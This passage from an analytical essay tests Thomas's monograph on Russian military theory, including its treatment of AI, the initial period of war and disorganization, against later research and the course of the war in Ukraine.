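Several of these assumptions rest on concepts Thomas describes in the monograph. Some authors treat AI as a multiplier in the correlation of forces, and others expect its main effect in or before the initial period of war. Puranen and Kukkola conclude that Russians see AI as "a tool of disruption and disorganisation" and more as a new capability than as something that transforms war. Chinese scholars expect AI to reshape military units and to merge human and machine thinking into a "hybrid intelligence". Russian scholars keep AI in a supporting role in command and seldom discuss how it would change the organisation of forces.

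This is good evidence that Thomas reported the vocabulary accurately, since two researchers with a more systematic method found the same concepts. The evidence is not fully independent, because they read many of the same journals and had read Thomas. They don't report how many articles support each assumption. They cite two articles for the claim that weapons could become five to fifteen times more effective, and a reader cannot tell whether most Russian officers would accept it.

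Other studies reached similar conclusions. CSIS's *In the Shadow of Ukraine* reports that Russian analysts generally think the nature of war is constant but its character will change rapidly. Gerasimov took a similar position in the debate over definitions. In *Russian Military Strategy*, Reach, Blanc and Geist (2022) found much evidence that Russia's strategy depended on destruction in the initial period of a war, and signs that its leaders were also hedging against a long war.

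The state's interest in military AI has also grown since the monograph was published. According to Puranen and Kukkola, Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and updated it in 2024. In 2021 the government made AI a priority of the arms programme for 2027 to 2033, and in 2022 the Defence Ministry adopted a concept for using AI in the armed forces. On capacity, however, Fink notes that Russia's civilian AI sector was smaller and narrower than those of the United States and China.

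### Did the writing predict how Russia would fight?

Puranen and Kukkola warn that the military journals do not entirely match how the Defence Ministry prepares for war, so even an accurate account of what officers write can be a poor guide to what the army does. Before 2022, theorists saw a shrinking role for armed struggle, and some thought deception and information technology might make it unnecessary. The ministry, meanwhile, kept developing weapons for limited high-technology wars and nuclear deterrence. The fighting in Ukraine became a large conventional war, which a Russian author has called a "watershed" that contradicts earlier theory.

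The Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military* warns that forecasts of the Russian threat will be dangerously flawed unless they start from current capabilities in Ukraine instead of assessments made before 2022. It also lists "institutional dishonesty" among the obstacles to rebuilding the army. The warning applies most to the weapon lists in Thomas's monograph. It applies less to the monograph's definitions of concepts, because a definition can be right even when the army applies the concept badly.

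Thomas's reading of the theorists on the initial period of war would suggest that Russia would attack first, as it did in February 2022. But the opening blow did not decide the war, which was still going on in August 2025. CSDS partly blames untested battalion and brigade groups that were short of soldiers and had not trained for intense combat at short notice. An analyst could have learned from Thomas why Russian planners valued the opening phase, but judging whether their units could win it required information on manning and training, which journal articles on military art do not supply.

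Ukraine's government and military command kept directing the defence, so Russia did not bring about the lasting "collapse" at the top of Donskov's scale of disorganization. It is harder to judge whether Russia reached the lower bands, because a command system can lose contact for hours and then recover.

The concept is more helpful in understanding drones. The February 2020 issue of *Military Thought* carried an article on training electronic warfare specialists to disorganize the control of foreign armies' robots. Such jamming gives the other side a reason to build drones that need no radio link for the final approach. In August 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) relayed a Russian military blogger's account of an interceptor with AI-based homing that needs no guidance after its catapult launch and destroys its target by ramming it. Another interceptor, the Skvorets PVO, shown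 at a Russian exhibition, has AI-based target capture.

These reports come from bloggers and manufacturers, so they are no stronger than the ones Thomas collected. If they are right, they fit Burenok's expectation that AI would be used in weapons with narrow tasks before it was used in command. They also fit Puranen and Kukkola's December 2025 judgement that AI was so far "mostly an emerging and imaginary element" in the war, since homing in on one target is a much narrower task than helping to run a campaign.

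The supply of drones does not fit well with Thomas's five factors, in which new methods start with leaders' requests to theorists. In SCEEUS's *Russia's Way of War* (2025), a collection from a Swedish research centre, Samuel Bendett describes how volunteers and other groups outside the state delivered tactical drones, vehicles and medical equipment to the troops. An analyst who followed only the General Staff's requests to its academies would have missed these deliveries.

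The idea that skill matters more than numbers has held up worst. Thomas's 2020 paper quotes a 2017 *Army Journal* article, according to which superior numbers no longer create "decisive prerequisites for defeating an enemy" because quality now matters more. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, found that Russian air power theorists wanted a larger force as well as advanced technology, including better air defences and long-range strike. They had discussed the Aerospace Forces' failures in Ukraine at length but had not proposed fundamental changes in strategy, doctrine or concepts. Thomas's account of pre-war air power ideas may therefore still describe what they believe. But he portrayed Russian officers as continually revising their forms and methods as war changes, whereas after three years of fighting these theorists mostly wanted more aircraft and better equipment.
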